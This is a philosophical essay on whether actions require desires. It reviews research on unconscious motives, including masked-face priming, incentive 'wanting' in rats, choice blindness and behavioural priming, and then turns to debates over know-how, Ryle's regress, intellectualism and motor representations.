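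One could reply that joy is a state Liz is in, like believing that it is raining, rather than something she does. That fits "she is happy" better than "she is trembling with fear" or "he is fuming", which describe bodily processes that build up and die down. A better reply is that the reasons that matter for action are reasons to use a means to something one wants, and Liz doesn't exult in order to achieve anything. The paper answers with the case of a man who wants his sweetheart to smile. It strikes him that she would smile if he broke out in joy, and this thought charms him so much that he does so without meaning to. He knows that his joy would get him what he wants, and this knowledge helps to make him joyful. But he is rather like Davidson's climber, and a defender of the standard account could say that his desire and belief have caused the joy in the wrong way.

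Even without that case, Liz's example shows that a response to reasons need not be an action in the ordinary sense, so the man's kick isn't an action just because he had good reason to be angry. Müller and Wong use voluntary control to separate actions from other responses. A sad person's voice drops whether she likes it or not, and someone who recoils from a sudden noise can't decide not to. The man could probably have aimed his foot elsewhere or held it back, so the kick is his action even though the anger is not. Goldie treated jumping for joy as a borderline case, and a person who leaps up when her team scores may not know whether she could have stayed in her seat.

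## Motives people do not know they have

A fan who leaps from her seat when her team scores at least knows that she is delighted. Psychologists have looked for cases in which people lack this kind of knowledge, either because a reaction they never felt influenced what they did or because they confidently give the wrong explanation for what they did. The experiments vary widely in quality. They bear most directly on whether agents must be aware of their desires, although some philosophers have drawn the bolder conclusion that much human action doesn't come from desires at all.

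### Smiles nobody noticed

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked 39 students to say whether each of a series of expressionless faces was male or female. Just before each one, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, smiling for some students, angry for others and blank for the rest. The expressionless face then replaced it so quickly that the students didn't notice the first face, a technique called masking. After eight rounds, each student received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink and could pour and drink as much as they liked, without knowing that the researchers were weighing it.

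On average, the hidden faces made no difference to how much students drank, but they seemed to affect those who had said beforehand they were thirsty. The researchers estimated that a student much thirstier than average would drink about 46 millilitres after smiles, 29 after blank faces and 12 after angry ones. The faces didn't seem to change the students' moods. Students rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, half of them before they touched the drink, and even the thirsty ones reported feeling no better after smiles than after angry faces.

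In a second study, 29 students took a single sip and said what they would pay for a can. Those who answered straight away offered 37 cents after smiles and 19 cents after angry faces. Those who first filled in a questionnaire about twenty different feelings offered 33 cents after smiles and 34 cents after angry faces, so the effect of the faces wore off quickly. The questionnaire again showed no difference in mood. Thirsty students wanted more of the drink after smiles, but they didn't find it any more delicious.

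Most psychologists already accepted that people can have a feeling without knowing what caused it, as when someone is anxious for no reason she can think of. Winkielman and colleagues made the stronger claim that a person can have a positive or negative reaction, and act on it, without feeling it at all, even when asked to pay attention to how she feels.

That is a lot to conclude from 39 people, divided among three kinds of face, when only the thirsty ones showed the effect. Finding no change in mood in so small a group doesn't establish that nobody felt anything. Some students may also have seen the faces. When asked to pick the hidden face from a pair, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time in the first study and 54 per cent in the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these results are consistent with nobody seeing the faces, but also with a few people occasionally glimpsing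 one. The researchers found no effect when they ran another round with the expressions switched. They suggested that the students had got used to the faces, which is possible, but they had no independent evidence of it.

The same laboratory later partly replicated this result. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) showed 50 students happy or angry faces, for 10 milliseconds in one group and a clearly visible 200 milliseconds in the other. Students drank more after happy faces, and thirst again strengthened the effect on drinking, though not on pouring. Whether the faces were visible made no detectable difference. In a second experiment with 48 students, half saw visible pictures of things such as dogs and guns, and half saw words for the same things. Those who saw pictures drank more after the pleasant ones, but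 this time thirst didn't matter. Mood ratings didn't change in either experiment, but the researchers say that showing the pictures have no effect on feelings would require much larger samples.

The older research behind these studies is less reliable. In 1993 Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc reported that people liked unfamiliar Chinese characters more after masked smiles and less after masked frowns. The psychology blog Replication Index, in *unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), points out that only 16 people saw the masked faces in the first experiment, and that all four of its key comparisons were barely significant, which would take considerable luck. The blogger tried similar experiments without success, and a reader reported at least five failed attempts to replicate the original. These unpublished failures are weak evidence too, but there seem to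 be few independent successes to weigh against them.

Even if the hidden smiles affected how much the thirsty students drank, the students knew they were thirsty and presumably poured the drink because they wanted some. The smiles would have made them want more. So the experiment may show that people are unaware of something that strengthens a desire, but it gives no reason to think the students drank without one.

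### "Wanting" a disgusting thing

Kent Berridge, one of the psychologists behind the drink study, thinks the word "wanting" covers different processes. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for a pull towards a reward or something associated with it. This pull typically surges when a cue for the reward appears and fades when the cue goes away. Wanting without quotation marks is what people usually mean by a desire for a goal, and it depends on what someone remembers and what she expects her action to bring about. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward, and it too can occur without being felt.

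Wanting something, expecting to enjoy it and enjoying it usually go together. The smell of bread pulls someone towards the bakery, she expects to enjoy a roll, and she does. But people and animals can want something more without enjoying it more. "Wanting" depends on a large brain system that uses dopamine, whereas a few small patches of tissue produce "liking". Stimulating other parts of the brain structures that contain those patches makes rats eat much more without seeming to enjoy the food more. Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop compulsive urges on medication that raises dopamine, apparently without any extra pleasure from what they pursue. Berridge also cites an experiment in which cocaine addicts worked for doses too weak for them to feel, and chose them over salt water.

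His most striking evidence comes from rats. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, water as salty as the Dead Sea would squirt into their mouths through a tube. The rats found this disgusting and learned to shrink from the lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever came before sugar water, and they approached and nibbled that one. A third lever was followed by nothing, and they ignored it.

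After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats overnight with drugs that made them crave salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never been in this state. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any squirts of liquid. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They were no more interested than before in the lever that had never been paired with liquid. A few days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

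The rats couldn't have learned that the salt had become pleasant, because they hadn't tasted it in their new state. An animal relying only on its memories of how the salt tasted would have stayed away. Berridge concludes that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction each time, by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with its current bodily state. The main tests involved only about a dozen rats, but there is earlier evidence for the same conclusion. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, experimenters had already found that salt-deprived rats seek out a sour or bitter flavour that they once tasted mixed with salt, even when it no longer contains any.

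The experiment separates present "wanting" from *past* liking. It does not show pure "wanting" without "liking", because more than 80 per cent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws towards the end of the lever's appearance, which is how rats respond to tastes they enjoy.

Nibbling the lever was no use to the rats. During training the salt had arrived whatever they did, so they had no reason to believe that nibbling would produce it. Like the woman in Hursthouse's example who rumples her lover's hair, they seem to have been drawn to do something without taking it as a means to anything else. This matters for a theory of action because it makes "wanting" a good candidate for a desire, in the broad sense, that doesn't represent a goal.

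But the case isn't conclusive. The rats picked out the salt lever and ignored the one that was paired with nothing, so their attraction to it must have depended on some information about salt. Someone who thinks all desires represent goals could say that the injections triggered an inborn desire for salt and that the lever reminded the rats of it. Berridge would reply that people who run short of salt for the first time don't necessarily crave it. They may just feel slightly ill until they come across something salty, and then crave it intensely. This suggests that the desire doesn't exist before the cue, but it leaves open what the desire represents once the cue has set it off.

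### Explaining a choice one did not make

People who do not know what moved them may also be sure of a false explanation. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this mistake in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

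In another study, students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the average share of intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. But students who named Tide explained that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

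Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what causes their behaviour, but infer it from general ideas about what usually makes people do such things. An onlooker with the same ideas would give the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that these explanations are often right, since the general ideas often are.

Ben Newell and David Shanks have objected that position may not have directly influenced the shoppers in the stocking study. If people look at things from left to right and tend to favour the latest one when they can't find any difference, then position affects only the order in which they see the stockings. A shopper who denies having chosen a pair because it was on the right may then be correct. The study also doesn't seem to be evidence against desires, since the shoppers wanted to pick the best pair and tried to. They couldn't explain why they chose one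 pair over the others, because their desire for the best pair didn't settle which one to take.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a more dramatic kind of error in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Many went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. One said they liked earrings, although the woman they had chosen wasn't wearing any.

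The researchers called this choice blindness, and the basic finding has held up better than most in this area. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications involving consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of people's own symptoms. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* concludes that people are much worse at explaining their choices than almost everyone supposes.

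But people who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested this with 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. The computer swapped the chosen picture in eight of the thirty rounds. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, people reported 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, before the researchers had explained anything, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps when asked whether they had noticed anything special. They could also pick out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened at those swaps much as they did at the reported ones.

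Ten people in that experiment never complained about any of the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture on the screen. They were playing along rather than mistaken about their own minds.

This doesn't refute choice blindness. The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original, and people could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported. They may have forgotten the others or never noticed them. It is also easier to suspect a computer error than to suspect that a photograph has changed in someone's hand. Grassi and colleagues think people in the original experiment may have kept quiet to avoid accusing the experimenter of cheating, but they didn't test that. Their results do show that failing to report a swap is a poor measure of failing to notice it, and that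 the early figures are probably too high.

When people really are fooled, their explanations can't be reports of what made them choose the face, because they never chose it. This is awkward for anyone who, like Anscombe, identifies intentional actions by asking the agent "Why?", since an invented answer can sound exactly like a true one. Davidson can at least say that the invented answer is wrong because the reason it gives didn't cause anything. Still, the participants did originally choose a face, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they chose it without preferring it. Unreliable self-explanations weaken the evidence that a particular desire was at work, but they aren't evidence that no desire was.

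### Walking slowly, and flexing a wrist

For about fifteen years, the most famous evidence of unconscious influence was an experiment on walking. In 1996 John Bargh and his colleagues asked students to unscramble sentences, some of which contained words associated with old age, and reported that these students then walked down the corridor more slowly than others. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews this work and two later studies. Bargh's two experiments had only 30 participants each, yet they found very large effects. In 1998 another group found effects about a quarter as big and too small to be statistically significant, but published them as evidence of something else. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues failed to find the effect using automatic timing. In a second experiment they found it, but only when they had led the experimenters to expect slow walking.

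Psychologists call this sort of influence behavioural or social priming. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments closely. Of the 18 attempts that involved at least one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. A large review by Dai and colleagues (2023) nevertheless concluded that priming is real, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only successes. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that no such correction is perfect, and according to Replication Index, the studies in that review with plans registered in advance also showed an average effect close to zero.

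This makes the drink experiments look a little less secure, since the original laboratory ran the one follow-up described above. But the students in 2005 got their instructions from a computer, with the experimenter out of sight, so the experimenter's expectations had less chance to influence them. The walking study may have lacked this safeguard.

If the walking effect had been real, it would have threatened the standard account more than any finding about thirst. The theory was that thinking of old age makes people act old without any desire to. The failure of this research therefore removes what would have been some of the best evidence that ideas alone can shape behaviour. Even if the effect had been real, the students would have been walking down the corridor because they wanted to leave, and only their speed would not have been explained by desire.

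People also often cite an experiment that Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Participants flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it and used a fast clock to note when they first felt the urge. They put the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but electrical activity in the brain had begun to build up about 350 milliseconds before that. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person knows about it. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and his colleagues offered another explanation. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and people with no reason to move at a particular time may tend to move when it happens to drift past a threshold. Averaging the recordings from before each movement would then produce a gradual rise, even though there was no early decision. On either explanation, the participants had already agreed to flex their wrists and were waiting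 to do it, so the experiment concerns when an intention takes effect and provides very little evidence about whether action needs a desire.

### Carruthers on the illusion of intentionality

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks philosophers of action have overlooked most of what people do. In *Illusions of Intentionality* (2025), which summarises one argument from his book *Explaining our Actions*, he claims that habitual actions, fast skilled actions and actions caused directly by emotion only *seem* to be intentional. He calls an action intentional if a person selects it in light of her beliefs and desires. He thinks people have a mental faculty for interpreting behaviour that automatically attributes beliefs and desires to whoever is acting, and that they apply it to themselves as readily as to others. Nisbett and Wilson held a similar view, but Carruthers draws a larger conclusion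 from it.

Carruthers gives the example of someone who grinds coffee every morning. At first she did it because she wanted coffee and knew the beans needed grinding. Now she stumbles into the kitchen, and the sight of it sets off the whole sequence. If asked, she says she wanted coffee, but Carruthers holds that she had no such goal in mind, "either consciously or unconsciously". People notice such habits only when they go wrong. For example, a man goes upstairs on a dark afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the bathroom light, and finds himself brushing his teeth.

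Returning a tennis serve is an example of skilled action. At 125 miles an hour, the ball reaches the player in about half a second, and Carruthers says anything the player sees takes almost that long to become conscious. A faster visual system, which guides movement without producing conscious experience, must therefore control most of the return. Afterwards the player says he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court, but Carruthers thinks this is false.

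Carruthers's example of emotional action is a hiker who turns and runs when a bear appears. He thinks an unconscious judgement of danger simultaneously produces a pounding heart, a sense that the bear is bad and an urge to retreat. Unless something inhibits it, the urge will make her run, possibly before she has any chance to deliberate. She may say later that she was desperate to get to safety, but Carruthers thinks she wasn't pursuing safety or any other goal.

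In *Which actions?*, Carruthers rejects a view he attributes to Wayne Wu, that people are passive when they act from habit, skill or emotion. He thinks such actions are as much the agent's own as her other spontaneous actions, though long reflection brings more of her values into play.

Carruthers is surely right that people explain their behaviour too easily, and that an explanation's coming easily is no evidence that it is true. But his three examples don't support his conclusion equally well. He says the tennis player's explanation is false if by "see" and "decide" the player means that he consciously saw and consciously decided, but Davidson never required either. A defender of the standard account can say that the player wanted to return the serve, that his visual system registered where the ball was going, and that the two together produced the stroke. To rule that out, Carruthers needs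 to show that no belief or desire of any kind guides the stroke, and the speed of the ball doesn't show that.

Carruthers says that an urge to retreat made the hiker run. If so, her running does come from a desire in the broad sense, since Davidson lists urges among the pro-attitudes. Like Kovach and DeLancey, Carruthers denies that the urge aims at safety. He may be right, but his claim is about what the urge represents, not whether she had one.

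His boldest claim is about the coffee, because there he denies an unconscious goal as well as a conscious one. But the only evidence in the example is that the kitchen reliably sets off the sequence, which would also be true of someone who wanted coffee every morning without thinking about it. The man with the toothbrush is much better evidence, because he went upstairs for scissors and it is hard to find anything else he wanted that brushing his teeth would have helped with.

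### From "unconscious" to "not a desire"

People sometimes argue as if a motive that nobody can report couldn't be a desire. Sigmund Freud, who made unconscious wishes famous, liked to describe a relevant demonstration with a hypnotised hospital patient. The doctor tells the patient to meet him with an open umbrella when he returns to the ward, and to hold it over his head. The patient wakes and, when the doctor returns, does exactly that. When the doctor asks what he is doing, the patient is embarrassed and makes a lame excuse about the rain outside.

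The patient's explanation is as false as the one about the earrings. But he waits for the doctor, fetches the umbrella, opens it and holds it in the right place, so he seems to be carrying out an intention without knowing where it came from. If the demonstration is at all accurate, someone can be trying to do something without knowing why.

Freud accepted that wishes can be unconscious but, as Berridge points out, thought it "quite out of the question" for emotions and feelings to be. Winkielman and Berridge disagree with him about feelings. That dispute doesn't affect the standard account, which needs only the unconscious desires that Freud accepted. Davidson accepted them too, and Hume's calm passions are at least hard to notice.

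Evidence that someone was unaware of a motive does not show whether the motive was a desire. It would rule out a desire only if desires were always accessible to the person who has them, and almost nobody in this debate believes they are. To decide the question, one has to look at how the behaviour itself works.

Two kinds of behavior would be evidence against a person's having a desire for a goal. The first is continuing to act after the result has lost its value to her, which psychologists test by spoiling a reward and seeing whether she still works for it. The second is not looking for another route when the usual one is blocked. Suppose the coffee drinker finds her grinder broken one morning. If she wants coffee, she should borrow a grinder, open a jar of instant or at least be annoyed. If she goes through the remaining steps with an empty pot, or walks away content, Carruthers is probably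 right that she didn't want coffee.

None of this would show that she acted without any desire, because she might have had an urge to go through the motions. To rule that out, one would need evidence that she feels no pull to continue when interrupted, feels no relief when she can go on, and does nothing to create a chance to start. It would also help if the same cue set off the behaviour equally well in people who wanted to do it, people who didn't care, and people who were trying to do something else. A defender of the standard account who still insisted that there must be a desire would then have no evidence for it except the behaviour.

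No experiment described here comes close to that standard. The thirsty students plainly wanted a drink. The people with the photographs had a preference, whatever they said afterwards. The rats may have lacked a goal, but the lever certainly attracted them. The man with the toothbrush is the most promising case, because what he did conflicted with what he had come to do. But his case is only an anecdote, and nobody asked whether he felt any inclination to finish brushing.

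## What knowing how to do something is

A tennis player who returns a fast serve may have no idea how she did it, but she still knows how to return a serve. A commentator who could describe the stroke perfectly might miss the ball. Philosophers call the player's practical knowledge know-how. People show it by doing something well, whether or not they can put it into words. If know-how is a kind of belief, the standard account already covers the player's skill, but otherwise the account leaves out something that contributes to what she does.

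### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued against those he called intellectualists, who held that an act is intelligent only because the person is also thinking of the right truths. Suppose a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent may memorise them all and still play badly because he doesn't see which tip fits the position, or how to apply it. Giving him another fact won't help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too.

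People can also have a skill without knowing the facts about it. A girl may cook well without ever having considered a general truth about cooking. As Ryle argued, recipes and maxims come from watching people who already have the skill.

Ryle himself thought that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain way, not first thinking and then acting. A graceful dancer doesn't make any movements that a clumsy one leaves out. Ryle also distinguished skills from blind habits. Drill can teach a recruit to march, or a circus seal to do tricks, without either using any intelligence. But a recruit who learns to shoot or read a map learns to notice his mistakes and correct them.

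### The regress

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates Ryle's main argument with a set of instructions that calls for a screwdriver. Following them is itself a skill, since one has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If every skill required instructions, people would need further instructions for following the first ones. Ryle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about how to act and let it guide them.
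2. Considering propositions is itself something people do well or badly. The bad chess player may think of the wrong maxim, or of the right one too late.
3. If the act is to be intelligent, the person must do this considering intelligently.
4. By step 1, she must therefore first consider another proposition, about how to consider the first.
5. She must do that intelligently too, which takes a third proposition, and so on for ever.
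6. So nobody could ever begin an intelligent act.
7. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

He compared this to a world in which everyone hopes to borrow money and nobody has any to lend.

The argument works well against step 1, but an intellectualist doesn't have to accept it. In 1975 Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting it to herself in words or thinking about it. According to *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), most philosophers seem to think Ginet basically disposed of the regress.

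The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes one attempt, by Brian Weatherson, to revive the regress argument without the claim about considering propositions. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot has acted intelligently, even though she didn't remember it on purpose. Suppose that bringing the right knowledge to bear at the right moment is always an exercise of know-how, and that know-how is just more knowledge of facts. Then she must bring that knowledge to bear as well, and the regress starts again.

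Jason Stanley replies that Ryle would face the same regress. If a person needs something further to use a fact she knows, she should also need something further to use her know-how. Ryle could naturally answer that people exercise know-how in acting, rather than first having it and then applying it. But Ginet could say the same about knowing how the door opens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that this kind of reply begs the question against Ryle by assuming mental states and representations that he would have disputed. That may be fair to Ryle, but it makes his argument less useful against anyone who accepts such states.

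Davidson did accept them, and the regress leaves his account alone, since he never required people to reason before they act.

### A way for Hannah to ride a bicycle

Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in their 2001 paper "Knowing How" with an argument that starts from grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers the question "Where can I find one?" The sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" seems to have the same structure, so it should be true if she knows a fact that answers the question "How could I ride one?" In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) likewise holds that learning to swim is learning the answer to "How could you swim?"

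This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many languages omit the "how". The French for "Marie knows how to swim" is literally "Marie knows to swim". Some philosophers report that in Italian, which has both forms, it can be true that Mario knows *how* to swim but doesn't know *to* swim. Intellectualists answer that the first half of the sentence is about how people in general swim and only the second half is about Mario.

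A more basic problem is that a person can know such a fact and still drown. Suppose an instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She is right, and he believes her. He now knows that this way of swimming is a way for him to swim, but he still can't safely jump in.

Stanley and Williamson therefore added a condition. In their definition, which *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some relevant way of riding such that:

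- she knows that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle; and
- she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

A mode of presentation is, roughly, a way of thinking about something. John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire, then realises that the man is himself. He was thinking about the same man all along, but once he thinks of him as "me", he behaves very differently. Stanley and Williamson hold that a skilled swimmer and a beginner know the same fact, but that the skilled swimmer thinks of it in a practical way.

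### What does "practical" add?

John Koethe suspected that the idea of a practical way of thinking already assumes know-how. Suppose Hannah thinks of a way of riding practically but doesn't know how to carry it out. She might be unable to ride, though nothing is stopping her. Stanley and Williamson seemed to accept that anyone who knows how to do something, and faces no obstacle, can do it. So thinking of a way of riding practically must include knowing how to carry it out, which is what the definition was meant to explain.

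Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, doesn't find this decisive, because Stanley and Williamson could give up the principle about obstacles and allow that people often know how to do things they can't do. But then it would be less clear what the practical way of thinking contributes to anyone's success.

His own objection is that the comparison with John's trousers fails. It is natural to say that John would have put out the fire sooner if he had thought of the man in the mirror as himself. Fred, by contrast, can't wiggle his ears. A reliable person shows him a way to do it and tells him that he could do it that way too. It would be odd to tell Fred that he only needs to think about that way a little differently.

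A pianist in the middle of a difficult passage can think of her finger movements as "*these* movements", in a way that the audience can't. For intellectualism to work, she must know how to play the passage because she can think of the movements this way. Glick finds no argument for this in Stanley's work, and it seems at least as likely that the pianist can think of them this way because she knows how to play the passage.

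Carlotta Pavese gives a clearer account, comparing a practical way of thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already perform. Similarly, someone who thinks of swimming in a practical way represents it as a combination of things she can already do. On this account, anyone who thinks of a task in this way is able to do it, which explicitly reintroduces ability into knowing how.

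An intellectualist can accept that, because the claim that know-how is knowledge of facts allows for a way of knowing facts that is open only to people who can act on them. And know-how can't just be ability, as an example from Katherine Hawley shows. Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps the packet, which she does without noticing. She is able to annoy him, and reliably does, but she doesn't know how to.

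However, the fact now explains very little. The swimmer and the beginner both know that this is a way for them to swim, so the "practical" way in which the swimmer knows it has to explain entirely why she can stay afloat. Calling her skill knowledge of a fact may still be correct, but it tells us less about her than the intellectualist seemed to promise.

### Typing without knowing where the keys are

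In 2014 Kristy Snyder and her colleagues gave 100 typists a typing test, then gave them 80 seconds to write the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. They typed about 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy, but on average they put only about 15 of the 26 letters in the right place. Their fingers went to the right keys several times a second, so in some sense they had the information, but they could state only part of it.

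Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found that skilled typists similarly didn't know which hand typed which letters, even though they could easily type whole words. In their experiment, described in Shepherd's *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (2017), the typists typed four-letter words, sometimes in full and sometimes without the letters that one hand would normally type. Leaving letters out made them much slower and less accurate.

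Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998) showed that people can also be wrong about a movement they have just made. They asked people to draw a line straight ahead on a tablet without seeing their hand. A computer displayed the line, but on some trials turned it left or right by up to ten degrees. People kept the displayed line straight by moving their hand to the other side. When asked which way their hand had gone, they mostly thought it had gone roughly straight ahead.

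Ball players make this kind of mistake outside the laboratory. When they catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times during its flight, but they think they are watching it all the way.

Critics of intellectualism conclude that people can have know-how without the matching knowledge of facts. Intellectualists usually reply that people can know facts they can't put into words. Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his method and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer knows that this is how he does it, and a typist could say the same while typing. This reply seems fair for the typists, but the ball players would reject a correct description of what their eyes do.

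An intellectualist can deal with these cases by adopting Robert Stalnaker's undemanding view of belief. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The players act in ways that would get them the catch if jumping ahead with their eyes were a good method, so they believe it is one, whatever they say. This saves the theory, but it makes "belief" about as broad as Davidson's "pro-attitude", since anything done well could count as showing a belief about how to do it.

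The best-known medical evidence on whether know-how depends on knowing facts is mixed. Surgeons treating a man known as H.M. for epilepsy removed parts of his brain, and he could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Over ten attempts, he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He didn't remember having done it before, so his improvement doesn't seem to have come from learning facts. But before each session someone had to tell him again what the task was, and he couldn't do it on purpose until they had. Pavese, Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer take this to show that his know-how still depended partly on knowledge of facts.

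All of these people had both a desire and an intention. The people with the tablet wanted to draw a straight line and knew that they were trying to, but they were unaware of how their hand drew it. Davidson could easily accept this, since they knew what they were doing under the description "drawing a straight line".

### How does an intention reach the hand?

Psychologists explain how the hand carries out an action by appealing to *motor representations*, inner states that specify how a movement should go and what it should bring about, within the limits of what the body can do in the time available. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia argued in 2014 that these have a different format from intentions. A motor representation is more like a map, while an intention to pick up a mug is more like a sentence, which people can combine with their beliefs when they reason about what to do.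 They compared two people who imagine playing basketball, a former player and someone who knows the game only in theory. The former player's imagined movements are subject to much the same bodily limits as real ones, whereas the other person's needn't be.

The *interface problem* is to explain how intentions and motor representations come to match. People who intend to pick up a mug usually reach for the mug, and this can't be luck. Shepherd adds that if motor representations are intelligent in their own right, as some philosophers believe, we risk having to say that one person contains two agents.

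Butterfill and Sinigaglia thought that an intention can refer to a motor representation by pointing to it. Someone can give directions by holding out a map and saying "Follow this route!", without translating the map into words. In the same way, an intention might amount to "Do *that*", with the motor representation supplying the details. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie objected that the person still has to pick out the right motor representation. To know which one suits her intention, she would already need some way of comparing the two, which is what the proposal was supposed to explain.

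Their own solution relies on learning. Practice at grasping things builds a *motor schema*, a stored outline of the movement that leaves details such as distance and width to be filled in each time. It also gives the person an *executable action concept*, a concept of grasping that she can reason with and that depends on the schema. When she uses the concept in an intention, the schema comes with it. Shepherd thinks this only moves the problem, because the concept belongs with reasoning and the schema with movement, and how they connect still needs to be explained.

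He proposes that intentions lead a "double life". An intention can contain a sentence-like part, which the person reasons with, and a motor part, which the systems that control movement can use directly. His evidence comes from experiments in which people try to hit a target with a cursor but can't see their hand. The cursor moves at an angle, often 45 degrees, to the hand's direction.

In one of these studies, Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer let people make a few attempts and then told them about the angle, so that they could aim to one side of the target. They corrected for it immediately, but then began to drift away from where they were aiming. The motor system was still adjusting to the mismatch between where they aimed and where the cursor went, even though the aim was working. Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry repeated the experiment with 320 attempts instead of 80, and by the end people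 had almost eliminated the error. Some said afterwards that they had changed their aim on purpose to counteract the drift.

These people were not leaving the details to their motor system, so pointing can't be the full explanation. In a later study, Day and colleagues asked people to say before each movement where they were aiming. The automatic adjustment was strongest around the place each person aimed at most often, and it weakened as they aimed further away from it. So the place they had consciously chosen shaped what the motor system learned.

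Shepherd infers that the intention must specify the aim in a form the motor system can use. The experiments show that information about the aim reaches the motor system, but it could have been translated into that form on the way. His proposal also raises the question of how the two parts of one intention connect. He replies that thinkers combine formats all the time, for instance when they reason about maps or rough quantities, so "this version of the interface problem is everyone's problem". That seems right, but it means nobody has fully solved it yet. He also allows that pointing may be enough for very familiar actions, such as picking up one's own coffee mug.

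The drift also bears on whether the motor system is intelligent. Ellen Fridland holds that motor control in skilled action is "intelligent all the way down", and Neil Levy thinks that motor representations give people knowledge because these representations adapt flexibly to circumstances. Stanley and Krakauer think that practice only makes movements smoother and less variable, and that the knowledge is found elsewhere. The drift favours Stanley and Krakauer, because a process that spoils a successful aim isn't responding to what the person is trying to do. But the same process normally helps, and cursors that misrepresent where one's hand went are rare outside laboratories.

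### Can skill start an action?

If know-how is knowledge of facts, as intellectualists hold, skill fits the standard account fairly easily. The tennis player wants to return the serve and knows that this is a way to do it, so she has a desire and a matching belief. Intentional action also provides an argument for intellectualism. Someone who cuts the right wire on a bomb by luck hasn't intentionally defused it, and the obvious explanation is that she didn't know cutting that wire would work. Kieran Setiya's counterexample is a man who has recovered from paralysis but doesn't believe it. He can try to clench his fist, and clench it intentionally, without believing that he will succeed. Pavese replies that the man may still think he has some chance, and that this could be enough.

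But even the leading intellectualists no longer say that skill is a stock of known facts. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) now regard a skill as a disposition to gain knowledge as it is needed, such as a baseball outfielder's knowledge of where a fly ball will land. This helps answer the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that facts learned in advance can't explain how experts handle situations they have never met. It also means that the outfielder's skill gives him beliefs but is not itself a belief or a desire, and the standard account has to assume the skill without explaining it.

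If know-how isn't knowledge of facts, a modest form of the standard account can survive. A typist intends to type a word, and she carries out that intention by using her skill to find the keys, without a further intention to press each one. This might also help explain why Davidson's climber didn't let go intentionally, since his hands didn't loosen through anything he knew how to do.

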